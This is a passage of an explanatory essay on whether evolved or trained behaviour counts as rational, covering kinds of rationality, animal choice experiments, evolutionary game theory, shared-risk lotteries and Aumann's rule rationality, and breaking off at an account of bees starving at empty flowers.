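# Evolved strategies and rational choice: whether behaviour that merely worked can count as rational, in animals, people and artificial agents

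## What does it mean to call a decision rational?

Rationality is a standard for judging beliefs, choices and behaviour. In ordinary speech, a decision is rational if somebody thought about it and had good grounds for it. Economists mostly use the word for choices that are consistent with one another, however the chooser arrived at them. Biologists can call behaviour rational simply because it serves survival and reproduction. Their usage comes from natural selection, the process by which inherited traits spread when their bearers leave more offspring than others do. These usages often agree, but they differ over behaviour that a clever agent would have chosen but that nobody actually chose.

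Pea plants behave in this way. A team from Oxford and from Tel-Hai College in Israel grew plants with roots split between two pots. Both pots had the same average nutrient concentration, but it was constant in one and varied in the other. According to Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to ‘gamble’* (2016), the plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 grams per litre or higher. A sensible adviser would have recommended the same. A stranded traveller who needs $900 for the fare home, and can take either a certain $800 or a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing, should choose the toss. The $800 is worth more on average, but it always leaves her stranded, whereas the toss gets her home half the time. A plant in poor soil is in a similar position because a constant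 supply would leave it short of what it needs, while a plant in rich soil has no reason to gamble because the constant supply is enough.

The plant has no nervous system, so nobody supposes that it worked this out. A simple growth response would be enough to produce the "gamble". Suppose root growth rises with nutrient concentration along an S-shaped curve, which steepens at the bottom and flattens at the top. In poor soil, the good spells in the variable pot would then add more growth than the bad spells take away, and in rich soil they would add less. Alex Kacelnik, the Oxford zoologist who co-wrote the study, declined to call the plants intelligent in the sense used for humans or other animals, and he admitted that the team did not know whether the plants' physiology had evolved to deal with risk. He was still happy to model their decisions as one would model an intelligent agent's. Biologists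 call a rule that maps situations to behaviour a strategy, without implying that anyone planned it.

Whether the pea's strategy is rational depends on the sense of the word, and Kacelnik distinguished three in a 2006 essay. A belief or action has process rationality (which he called PP-rationality, for philosophers and psychologists) if the agent reached it by reasoning from appropriate reasons. Choices have consistency rationality (E-rationality, for economists) if they fit together as maximising a single quantity, whatever produced them. Behaviour has biological rationality (B-rationality) if it maximises inclusive fitness in the circumstances that shaped it. Fitness is reproductive success relative to others in the population, and inclusive fitness also counts effects on relatives.

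### The process behind the choice

A healthy stomach releases acid and enzymes at the right times and digests its contents well. Kacelnik points out that these good results cannot make it rational in the process sense, because it has no beliefs to reason from.

His example of the chess master is harder to classify. She looks at a position, a few candidate moves come to mind, and she compares them. The comparison is clearly reasoning, but the candidates arise unconsciously, and she may be unable to explain why she thought of these moves and not thirty others. If every step from reasons to action has to pass through conscious thought, then even chess, the stock example of cold calculation, mostly fails to count as rational. If unconscious steps may count, we need another way to distinguish them from bodily processes such as digestion.

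Biologists have taken the more permissive line, largely because they cannot observe consciousness in animals. Bateson (2010), in *Rational Choice Behavior*, counts a process of choice as rational if the behaviour gives evidence that the animal represents the state of the world and uses that information flexibly in pursuit of a goal. Such evidence is hard to get. In her example, an animal learns, pair by pair, that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E, where the winner is the item that brings a reward. Experimenters then offer B against D for the first time. Each has brought a reward in half of its earlier appearances, so past rewards alone favour neither, but most animals pick B, just as they would if they had worked out the whole order. However, B has also been paired with A, which always wins, and D with E, which always loses. If an item gains some value from the one it appears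 with, the animal will prefer B without representing any order. Bateson suspects that one can always find an explanation based on learned associations. She also follows Morgan's canon, the rule that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental process where a lower one would explain its behaviour, and by that rule there is little evidence of process rationality in animals.

Experiments on chimpanzees have since challenged that verdict. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, gave the animals one clue to where food was hidden and then a conflicting one. The chimpanzees kept their first belief when the new evidence was weaker and changed it when the new evidence was stronger. Association alone could explain this result if one sort of clue had led to food more reliably than another, and so formed a stronger association. A further experiment,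 described in the conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), is harder to explain this way. Twenty-two chimpanzees chose a place because they had seen what looked like food through blurry glass or heard something rattle. The experimenter then revealed that the "food" was a picture of an apple glued to a screen, or that a stone could account for the rattle. The animals had no new evidence for the other place, but they switched to it significantly more often than when the original clue remained sound.

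One could still say that seeing a stone cancels a chimpanzee's attraction to a rattle. That explanation is beginning to look ad hoc, though it is not absurd. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* contrasts chimpanzees with an amoeba, which follows chemical signals towards food and so responds to evidence without reflecting on it. Jan Engelmann, one of the experimenters, told the magazine that the chimpanzees' behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Behaviour alone probably cannot support a stronger conclusion, even in the sharper tests in which psychologists change the value of an outcome and watch whether the behaviour changes with it.

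### The pattern of choices

Economists look only at what an agent chooses, not at the hidden reasoning behind the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces this shift to the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for preference and Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from observed choices. The simplest requirement is transitivity. Someone who chooses a cherry over a pear and a pear over an apple should choose a cherry over an apple. Another is regularity, which means that adding an inferior option to the menu should not make an existing option more popular.

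The full theory deals with prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with their probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Suppose that an agent can rank any two prospects and ranks them transitively. Suppose also that when she ranks P above Q and Q above R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good to her as Q, and that mixing two prospects with a third, in the same proportions, never reverses her ranking of them. Then there is a function u on outcomes such that she prefers whichever prospect has the higher value of

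V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The function u is her utility. In general, utility is the quantity that an observer can describe an agent's consistent choices as maximising. The theorem does not require her to calculate the sum, know u, or even have a mind. Because of this, we can easily extend the notion from shoppers to bees, but we learn very little from it about how either of them decides.

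Explaining choices by their utility is circular, as Kacelnik insists. We say a shopper took the cherry because it had more utility for her, but we know it had more utility only because she took it. Bateson points out that nobody can measure utility apart from what people choose, so utility cannot explain any single choice. A pattern of choices can still contradict the theory. No utility function fits a shopper who takes the cherry over the pear, the pear over the apple and the apple over the cherry. Economists can therefore test whether choices are consistent, and people's choices sometimes are not. In one experiment that Bateson recounts, shoppers bought more large cans of an expensive brand of baked beans once the shelf also held small cans of the same brand at a worse price. This violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should not make an existing one more likely to be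 chosen. Foraging hummingbirds have made similar choices among artificial flowers.

Even that test depends on something outside the choices. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, retells a story that the economist Amartya Sen made famous. A guest leaves the last apple on the table because she does not want to look greedy, but she would have taken one if there had been two. The weak axiom of revealed preference says that whoever picks x when y is available must not pick y on another occasion when x is available too. The guest breaks it by choosing no apple over an apple in one case and an apple over no apple in the other, yet her behaviour makes sense. An economist could remove the inconsistency by treating "the last apple" and "one apple of two" as different options. But an economist who may redescribe options at will can make any set of choices consistent, so no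 choices could fail the test. To know which redescriptions are fair, we need to know what the guest cared about. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded more generally that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something external to them, such as objectives, values or norms. The argument seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who hoped to study rationality without asking about motives.

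### The result for fitness

Biological rationality seems to have an advantage here because fitness, unlike utility, can in principle be counted, although hardly anyone can count it for a single decision. To learn how a hummingbird's choice of flower affects its fitness, a researcher would have to compare the lifetime reproductive success of birds that fed on different flowers. The bird cannot observe its fitness when choosing either. Biologists therefore assume that selection has equipped animals to maximise some more immediate quantity that correlates with fitness, and they try to identify it. For a foraging bird it may be the net rate of energy intake, for a small bird on a winter's day the probability of surviving the night, and for a worker bee the ratio of energy gained to energy spent.

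That research has been very successful, but it does not test whether animals are biologically rational. Bateson says that behavioural ecologists start by assuming they are, and that the definition is "in some sense" trivial. When one currency fails to predict the behaviour, the researcher tries another. The clause about the circumstances that shaped the behaviour also protects the claim from counterexamples. A hedgehog that rolls into a ball in front of a car dies because of a habit that protected its ancestors from predators, but it is still biologically rational by definition, because cars were not among the circumstances that shaped the habit. Someone has to decide what those circumstances were, usually without any record of them.

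Many evolved strategies are heuristics, simple decision rules that ignore some of the available information. Bateson considers the rule of choosing the option that ranks highest on the most attributes, regardless of the size of the differences. This rule is quick and takes little brainpower, but it would produce inconsistencies like the baked-bean one. She argues that such rules survive because their benefits outweigh their drawbacks overall. Her argument is close to the game theorist Robert Aumann's distinction between rational rules and rational acts.

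### Rational in one sense and not in another

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate to given goals under given constraints, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. The cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements has one substantively rational answer, however anyone arrives at it. For a travelling salesman with many towns to visit, a shortest route exists, but no computer can find it in reasonable time, so the best anyone can do is use a good procedure. Chess experts, similarly, seldom examine as many as 100 branches and stop at a move that is good enough. Procedural rationality is close to Kacelnik's process rationality. Substantive rationality matches neither of his other two senses exactly, because Simon takes the goal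 as given, whereas economists infer it from the choices and biologists fix it in advance as fitness.

Thinking harder can lead to worse results, even in trivial tasks. Simon describes experiments in which people predict the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% X and 30% O. Anyone who always says X will be right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does this. People look for a pattern instead and say X about 70% of the time, which makes them right in about 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases.

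The stomach and the pea root are biologically rational, or nearly so, but have no process rationality. Sen's guest has excellent reasons but violates an axiom of consistency. A couple who think carefully, decide against having children and plan the rest of their lives accordingly may be rational in both process and consistency, though their fitness is zero. A price-comparison program that always ranks the cheaper offer first is consistent but does no reasoning.

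An animal can be biologically rational even if its choices are inconsistent. The foods available now may indicate which foods will soon appear or disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing work by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, reports that in that case, choices that violate transitivity over time can bring in the most food. Consistency also does not guarantee success. An animal that reliably maximised the number of pebbles it swallowed would satisfy all the economists' axioms but starve. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, credit Kacelnik and two colleagues with showing that these axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviour to be biologically adaptive.

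### Artificial agents

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in information about its situation and acts on it, for example by moving a piece in a game or running commands on another computer. Its policy is its mapping from situations to actions, so a policy is a strategy in the sense already given. The policies of the systems discussed here come from training rather than being written out by programmers. Training repeatedly adjusts a system's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) so that its outputs score better on a chosen measure. A language model is a system trained in this way to continue text, at first by predicting the next piece of text in a large body of human writing and then, usually, by further training on answers scored by people or automatic checks.

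Training keeps behaviour that raised the score, much as natural selection keeps behaviour that led to more offspring, and neither requires the behaviour to come from reasoning. A trained system that makes the move a clever agent would make may have compared the alternatives, or it may be more like the pea root, with a response that happened to score well in similar situations. Language models add a complication that roots and stomachs don't, because they learned from the writing of people who gave reasons for what they did, and they readily give reasons of their own.

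## Does natural selection favour what a rational agent would choose?

Biologists who want to know which trait will spread often put themselves in the animal's place. They list the things it could do, ask which would leave it with the most offspring, and expect selection to have favoured that option. The philosopher Elliott Sober (1998), in *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution*, called this the heuristic of personification. According to the heuristic, natural selection will favour a trait over the alternatives if and only if a rational agent who wanted to maximise her fitness would choose that trait over them. Biologists can use it without supposing that the animal deliberates, as long as selection and deliberation lead to the same result. If they always did, any biologically rational behaviour would also be what a good reasoner with that goal would choose.

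The heuristic saves work because it needs only a list of options and their payoffs. To predict evolution directly, a biologist would have to know how offspring inherit the trait, which variants exist and who interacts with whom, and then follow the variants over many generations. Hardly anyone knows all this about a behaviour. The heuristic can also make sense of behaviour that would otherwise look irrational. In his review *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes a Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*, whose workers close the nest entrance at the end of each day. Some of them do this from the outside and die in the cold overnight. An ant might choose to do this if it wanted to protect its sisters more than it wanted to survive.

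Samir Okasha, whose 2018 book Birch was reviewing, thinks biologists may treat an organism as an agent because its adaptations all seem to serve one purpose. Genes also meet that standard, but most animal groups do not. Neither does natural selection itself, which is a process and does not reliably maximise anything. Birch objects that a watch would meet the standard too, since its parts serve one purpose, yet nobody explains a watch by treating it as an agent with a goal. He suggests that it makes sense to treat organisms as agents because they behave flexibly. They face something like options, which an observer can rank by their effect on inclusive fitness. A gene faces no options. When biologists imagine a gene "choosing" to help its bearer, they are picturing one version of the gene gradually displacing another across a population. Birch's account seems better because it explains why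 we ask whether an animal is rational but never ask this about a watch.

### Cooperators that meet cooperators

Sober argued that the heuristic sometimes fails, and two of his three differences between deliberation and evolution come from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets more by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Under the dominance principle, an agent should take an option that does better in every case, so a rational player who cares only about her own payoff defects.

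Now let the payoffs be offspring, and let each organism inherit its behaviour from its parent. Call the share of cooperators in the population p, and let r be the degree to which like meets like, from 0 for random pairing to 1 if cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors only defectors. Then a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)p, while a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)p. On average they earn

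cooperators: 3(r + (1 − r)p)

defectors: 5(1 − r)p + 1 − (1 − r)p = 1 + 4(1 − r)p

and the cooperators' advantage is the difference, 3r − 1 − (1 − r)p. With random pairing this is −1 − p, so cooperation always declines. At r = 0.5 it is (1 − p)/2, which stays positive until everyone cooperates. If a tenth of the population cooperates, for example, cooperators earn 1.65 and defectors 1.2. For values of r between a third and a half the population settles at a mixture. At r = 0.4, a third of its members end up cooperating.

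Cooperation spreads here even though every cooperator would have done better by defecting against the partner it had. Cooperators still earn more on average than defectors because their partners cooperate more often. A player who deliberates takes her partner as given and compares her two acts, but selection depends on the average success of everyone who carries each trait, which is affected by whom they meet. This can happen under ordinary conditions. Where offspring settle close to where they were born, for instance, neighbours are often relatives and tend to share the trait.

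Sober's second case is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two players know they will play exactly ten rounds. In the last round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the ninth round too, and by the same reasoning they defect from the start. Selection does not work backwards from the end. In a population where some organisms always defect and others play tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each over the ten rounds. A defector earns 14 against tit for tat, which gets 9, and two defectors earn 10 each. Under random pairing, tit for tat averages 9 + 21p and defection 10 + 4p, where p is now the share of tit-for-tat players, so tit for tat spreads once p exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. A variant that copied its partner for nine rounds and then defected would do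 better still, and variants that defected earlier and earlier might then spread. But this can happen only if such variants arise, whereas a deliberator can consider strategies that nobody has ever played.

### A rational agent who would cooperate

The one-shot case refutes the heuristic only if rational agents follow the dominance principle, and Sober made his conclusion conditional on that. Decision theorists disagree about the principle mainly because of Newcomb's problem. In it, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected you also to take an open box containing a thousand dollars. She has already made her prediction, so taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more whatever she predicted, but people who take only the closed box nearly always end up with more money.

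Two theories of expected utility give different answers. In Leonard Savage's theory, an agent uses the same probabilities for the state of the world whichever act she is considering. In Richard Jeffrey's, set out in *The Logic of Decision*, she uses probabilities that are conditional on the act, so that her own choice can be evidence about the state of the world:

Savage: value of act B = the sum over all states A of pr(A) × payoff of B in A

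Jeffrey: value of act B = the sum over all states A of pr(A | B) × payoff of B in A

The philosopher Brian Skyrms noticed that biologists need both formulas. If pairing is random, the average fitness of a strategy has the form of Savage's expectation (Skyrms 2002). If like tends to meet like, the chance of meeting a cooperator depends on the strategy, and average fitness has the form of Jeffrey's expectation. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1994) concluded that Jeffrey's theory is the right framework for evolutionary games with correlated partners. In the example above, with r = 0.5 and a tenth of the population cooperating, a Jeffrey agent gives her partner a 55% chance of cooperating if she cooperates and a 5% chance if she defects. She expects 1.65 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. These equal the average fitnesses of the two strategies, so she cooperates, and the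 heuristic works for her.

However, it counts an agent as rational when she cooperates while knowing that her cooperation has no influence on her partner, a choice many people find irrational. Jeffrey amended his theory in the second edition of 1983 to respect dominance, by requiring that an agent still prefer an act once she has decided on it. An agent who has decided to cooperate expects a cooperative partner, so she would gain by switching to defection. The amended theory therefore tells her to defect, and the mismatch with evolution returns.

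The dispute looks less puzzling if we separate two questions. We can use dominance to answer the first, what to do with the partner one happens to have, and Jeffrey's original formula to answer the second, which type it would be best to be, given the partners that each type tends to meet. The organisms in the model never face the first question because their behaviour is inborn, and selection settles the second. So Skyrms's result is correct as mathematics, but it gives an individual deliberator no new reason to cooperate unless she can somehow choose her type.

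### Changing what the agent wants

One can also keep the dominance principle and give the agent a different goal. The ants that seal their nest from outside already suggest one. In *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (2016), Okasha and Martens tested whether a rational agent who maximised inclusive fitness would always choose what evolves. They began with a simple kind of altruism, in which an altruist pays a cost c and gives its partner a benefit b, whatever the partner does. The altruistic type then spreads whenever

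rb > c,

a condition known as Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. An agent who cares only about her own payoff still refuses to help. But suppose her utility is her own payoff plus r times her partner's. Helping costs her c and gives her partner b, which she counts as rb, so it raises her utility by rb − c whatever the partner does. She helps in exactly the cases in which altruism spreads.

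This result depends on costs and benefits being additive, and in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 they are not. Cooperating costs the agent 2 if her partner cooperates and 1 if he defects, and it gives him 3 if he cooperates and 4 if he defects. The table shows three utility functions applied to this game at r = 0.5. The last comes from the biologist Alan Grafen, who in 1979 proposed a weighted average of what the agent would get if her partner did the same as she did, with weight r, and what she gets given his actual choice, with weight 1 − r.

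| What the agent maximises | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own offspring | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Her own offspring plus half her partner's | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Grafen's weighted average | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

An agent with the second utility function should defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. If two such agents play the same strategy, the only strategy that neither can improve on is to cooperate two-thirds of the time. But selection at r = 0.5 spreads cooperation through the whole population, so this form of inclusive fitness makes the wrong prediction. Grafen's average makes the right one, because cooperating is then never worse than defecting and is better against a defector. For any r, an agent using Grafen's average in a population with a share p of cooperators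 gets an average utility of 3(r + (1 − r)p) from cooperating and 1 + 4(1 − r)p from defecting, which are the fitnesses we started with.

This is unsurprising, because an agent who maximises Grafen's function acts as if her partner would copy her with probability r. The function builds into the utilities the correlation that Jeffrey builds into the probabilities. Okasha and Martens point out that even when payoffs are additive, Grafen's average predicts evolution as well as inclusive fitness does, so the success of inclusive fitness in that case does not make it the single correct goal of behaviour. The heuristic is also much less useful if biologists must first solve the evolutionary equations to find out which utility function makes it give the right answer.

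### Risks that a whole type shares

Okasha thinks most alleged conflicts between evolution and rationality disappear with a suitable utility function, but some conflicts over risk do not. His main example comes from the economist Arthur Robson. Each organism enters one of two lotteries. A gives it 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, and B gives it 1 or 8. Nobody who wants more offspring could prefer B, however cautious they are, because B has the same chance of producing only 1 offspring and its better outcome is 8 instead of 9.

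Yet natural selection can favour B. Suppose one inherited type always enters lottery A and another always enters lottery B. In A, a single coin toss each generation decides whether every A-type has 9 offspring or 1, as a good or bad summer might, so the type multiplies by 9 in some generations and by 1 in the rest. In B, each organism has its own coin toss. In a large population, about half the B-types have 8 offspring and half have 1, so the type multiplies by about 4.5 in every generation. Birch borrows terms from finance and calls the A-types' risk aggregate and the B-types' risk idiosyncratic.

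Growth over several generations is a product. If a type multiplies by w₁, w₂, …, wₙ in successive generations, then its typical growth per generation is the geometric mean,

(w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ)^(1/n).

Over a long run with equal numbers of good and bad years, the A-types' typical growth is √(9 × 1) = 3 per generation, compared with 4.5 for the B-types. After ten generations, five of them good, one A-type has about 59,000 descendants and one B-type about 3.4 million. According to the geometric mean principle, selection in a changeable environment favours the type with the highest geometric mean of average reproductive output across the possible environments. Disasters that affect every bearer of a trait at once lower this mean sharply. If no bearer reproduces in a given year, the trait dies out, however well it did before.

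The average number of descendants gives the opposite ranking. One A-type averages 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, descendants after ten generations, because a few very lucky sequences pull up the average. But the A-types are ahead of the B-types only if at least seven of the ten years are good, which happens about 17% of the time, and the chance shrinks towards zero as the generations pass. The B-types' advantage depends on all the A-types sharing one coin. If every A-type had its own, the type would multiply by 5 each generation and beat the B-types.

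A third type, whose members each enter lottery A with probability 1/7 and lottery B otherwise, would beat both. It multiplies by about 5.14 in good years and by 4 in bad years, which gives a geometric mean of about 4.54. Yet an organism that wanted as many offspring as possible would have no reason to choose at random here. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* gives a general model of such cases, in which each individual makes one choice in its life and its type fixes the probability of each option, from 0 to 1. Behaviour can be irrational from the individual's perspective without being irrational from the population's.

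The same mathematics can produce the odd guessing that Simon described, in which people who face a sequence that is 70% X say X about 70% of the time. If 70% of years are wet and 30% are dry, and animals that nest on high ground raise young only in wet years while those that nest low raise young only in dry ones, a type that always nests high dies out in the first dry year. If a fraction f of a type's members nest high, its long-run growth is proportional to f^0.7 × (1 − f)^0.3, which is greatest when f is 0.7. A habit that loses points in the laboratory could therefore have been the best one available where everyone shared the same weather. This does not show that people match probabilities for that reason, and a wrong guess in Simon's task does not end anyone's lineage.

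Okasha concludes that selection produces irrational preferences in cases like Robson's, since no utility function reconciles them with the standard theory. He also builds a model in which a population evolves the Allais paradox. Members of the population prefer one lottery to another, but reverse the preference when the same payoff is added to both. This breaks the axiom that mixing each of two prospects with the same third one should not change which is preferred. The reversal arises in his model because the two pairs of lotteries differ in how much of their risk is shared.

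Birch accepts the mathematics but describes the conflict differently. He compares the gene to an influential investor who holds shares in many companies. She fears a crisis that would hit the whole country, so she persuades several of the companies to move abroad. The move is costly and risky for each company, but it protects her because they will no longer all fail at once. Similarly, a gene's copies do better over time if their bearers give up some expected offspring to avoid a shared risk. On this view, selection still favours what a rational agent would choose, provided the gene is treated as the agent.

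Birch's reply explains well why B wins, but it gives up part of the heuristic's appeal, which was that the organism behaves flexibly and faces options. The gene in his comparison is, as he says, an abstraction, and the organism does not experience the lineage's long-run growth. If we ask whether the organism's choice is rational for the organism, Okasha's answer still holds.

Nobody knows how often real animals face such choices. Robson and another economist, Larry Samuelson, have speculated that these choices may explain why people worry more about epidemics and air accidents than about driving and diet. Dangers beyond our control tend to harm many people at once, while those partly within our control tend to harm people one at a time. We might therefore have evolved to treat a lack of control as a sign of shared risk. Birch finds the idea tantalising but says it needs experimental evidence.

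### What foraging animals choose

Experiments on foraging usually concern something much smaller, such as which of two feeders a bird visits. They assume that selection has made the animal pursue an immediate quantity like energy, and that assumption can produce surprisingly exact predictions. Suppose that a starling can reach food worth G joules either by flying or by walking. Flying takes t₁ seconds and uses c₁ joules per second, while walking takes t₂ seconds and uses c₂. The bird's net rate of gain is the energy it keeps divided by the time it takes:

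flying: (G − c₁t₁)/t₁ = G/t₁ − c₁

walking: (G − c₂t₂)/t₂ = G/t₂ − c₂

A bird that maximises its net rate of energy gain should be indifferent between flying and walking when both give the same net rate, which happens when t₂ = G/(G/t₁ − c₁ + c₂). A bird that maximises energy gained per unit of energy spent should be indifferent when both trips use the same energy, so that t₂ = c₁t₁/c₂. These predictions can be far apart. With made-up figures of 600 joules for the food (G), a ten-second flight (t₁) at 30 joules per second (c₁), and walking at 2 joules per second (c₂), the net-rate maximiser will walk only if walking takes less than about 19 seconds, while the efficiency maximiser will walk for up to 150. Kacelnik and his colleagues gave starlings such a choice and varied the amount of walking needed, and the birds' trade-offs were close to those of a net-rate maximiser. This is good evidence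 about which quantity starlings pursue, but weaker evidence that they are rational in any further sense, since the experimenters would have called an efficient starling rational too.

Rufous hummingbirds also appeared to choose irrationally in an experiment that *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* re-examines. The birds chose first between two kinds of artificial flower and then among three, or the other way round. One flower held 15 microlitres of 40% sugar solution and another held 45 microlitres of 30%. The third, the decoy, held 10 microlitres of 35%. Each bird kept choosing until it had visited the first two flowers at least 150 times in total. With the decoy present, the birds' preference for the 45-microlitre flower over the 15-microlitre one became significantly stronger. An animal that gave each flower a fixed value should have preferred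 one to the other equally strongly with or without the decoy.

In Bateson's example, shoppers bought more large cans of baked beans when the shelf also held a plainly worse version. The same effect in hummingbirds should have made the 15-microlitre flower more popular, because the decoy was worse than that flower in both volume and concentration, but the 45-microlitre flower gained instead. A simpler explanation is that the decoy left the birds short of energy. The net rates of intake were 81.9 joules per second for the 15-microlitre flower, 92.0 for the 45-microlitre flower and 59.5 for the decoy, and the birds chose the decoy about 20% of the time. If they divided their other visits equally, their average intake fell from about 87 to about 81. A hungrier bird may reasonably want something different, just as a shopper may buy different food before and after lunch. Experimenters can test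 this explanation by giving the birds extra food, so that their energy reserves are the same with and without the decoy. If the birds' preferences are truly inconsistent, the decoy should still change their choices.

*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* reports that clear failures of transitivity are relatively scarce in the human and animal data that researchers have analysed. Primates, birds, fish, bees and even slime moulds have made transitive choices, according to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*. Male fruit flies ranked females from ten inbred strains in one consistent order. Ten strains make 45 pairs, and deciding each pair by coin toss would produce a consistent order about once in ten million attempts. As the same paper notes, the flies' consistent order does not show that they maximise a utility function. Choices between pairs of single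 items cannot show whether an animal prefers more of a good thing to less, so a stronger test has to vary the amounts as well.

Transitivity can also fail for good reasons. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows this with a model of a forager for which the food on offer now is a sign of the food to come. In an invented example of how this produces a cycle, a forager can take a berry (2 units of energy in 1 minute), a nut (5 units in 3 minutes) or a root (7 units in 5 minutes), and whatever it leaves is gone afterwards.

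- Berries and nuts appear together in rich places, where the next few minutes bring 1.6 units each. Over three minutes, taking the berry yields 2 + 2 × 1.6 = 5.2 units and the nut yields 5, so the forager takes the berry.
- Nuts and roots appear together in middling places, where each minute brings 1.2 units. Over five minutes, the nut yields 5 + 2 × 1.2 = 7.4 and the root 7, so it takes the nut.
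- Berries and roots appear together in poor places, where each minute brings 1 unit. Over five minutes, the berry yields 2 + 4 × 1 = 6 and the root 7, so it takes the root.

The forager prefers berry to nut, nut to root and root to berry. If it forced itself to be transitive, it would eat less.

### Whether a new description removes the inconsistency

An economist would reply that this forager is consistent. It chose between a berry followed by four lean minutes and a root that took up those minutes, rather than just between a berry and a root. If we describe all its options this way, it takes the larger amount every time. Martens and Huneman (2017) defend a general version of this reply. They argue that when selection seems to favour breaking an axiom, either there is no violation once the case is properly described, or no adaptive solution exists.

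In the forager's case the reply succeeds, because someone who had never seen the animal choose could measure how much food follows each pair. The redescription also makes a prediction that could prove false. If an experimenter broke the link between the current options and future food, a forager that learned this should stop choosing in a cycle. The explanation of the hummingbirds' behaviour can be tested in a similar way. These redescriptions meet Sen's demand for something external to the choices, and they remove the irrationality.

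This is harder to say of the nematode worms in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*. At one combination of doses, the worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can show such a cycle even if each member is consistent, because members may rank the smells differently, but the experimenters ruled this out. They traced the cycle to how the smells affect one another within single sensory neurons. We could still avoid breaking any axiom by calling diacetyl beside trimethylthiazole a different option from diacetyl beside isoamyl alcohol. But unless someone finds that the pairings indicate different food or different dangers, this would only hide the inconsistency to save the axiom.

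Such quirks may survive selection because it acts on how a whole rule performs. The worms' cycle, for example, appeared only at carefully adjusted doses, so it may have done their ancestors no harm. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, note that several rules may do equally well where they evolved and yet differ greatly in a new environment such as a laboratory. They illustrate this with the matching law, according to which animals divide their responses among options in proportion to the rewards obtained from each, even where another division would earn more. But they also warn that the researcher may be wrong about what is optimal, because she worked out the best choice for too simple a setting.

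Robson's lotteries could also be redescribed. We could count an offspring born in a year when everyone in lottery A has nine as a different outcome from an offspring born in a year when everyone in lottery A has one. The difference is measurable, because when most of the population enters A, each offspring makes up a smaller share of the next generation in the good year. An organism that cared about that share could have a reason to enter lottery B. But this goes further than redescribing the forager's berry, which left the animal wanting as much food as before. It replaces an organism that wants offspring with one that wants a large share of the next generation, and the only evidence that it wants this is that selection favoured the types that behaved as if they did.

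## Can a rule be rational when some of the acts it produces are not?

Another defence of odd behaviour keeps the options the same but assesses the rule behind the choice. Aumann distinguishes act rationality, which means choosing the best act in each situation, from rule rationality, which means following the rule that does best overall in a kind of situation, even if it does badly in a particular case. He was using the terms by 1995 and still defended the idea in a 2025 lecture, *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour*. In *Rule Rationality* (2017), he uses it to reconcile two schools of economists. Mainstream economists assume that people act in their own interest, while behavioural economists find in experiments that people rely on rules of thumb and make systematic mistakes. Aumann thinks both are right, because the rules evolved to work in ordinary situations and the experimenters study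 unusual ones.

Aumann models the distinction on one from utilitarianism, which holds that people should do whatever brings the greatest total benefit to society. In a lecture that the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings published, he discusses Raskolnikov, who murders an old moneylender in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. Raskolnikov thinks that society would be better off without her and that he could make better use of her money. He might be right if we assess each act separately, as Jeremy Bentham proposed. John Stuart Mill and later the economist John Harsanyi assessed rules instead. A general rule against murder benefits society, so Raskolnikov should follow it even if this one murder would do some good. Aumann draws the same distinction between acts and rules, but he considers the benefit to the agent instead of to society.

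### Bees at empty flowers

Around 1985, the German entomologist Andreas Bertsch released young bees into a field of blue and yellow artificial flowers. At first only the blue flowers gave nectar, and the bees learned to visit them. After a few weeks he switched the nectar to the yellow flowers. The bees kept returning to the blue flowers, never tried a yellow one, and starved. Bertsch did not publish the experiment. It is known through Aumann's account, which is vague about how long each stage lasted and does not give the number of bees.

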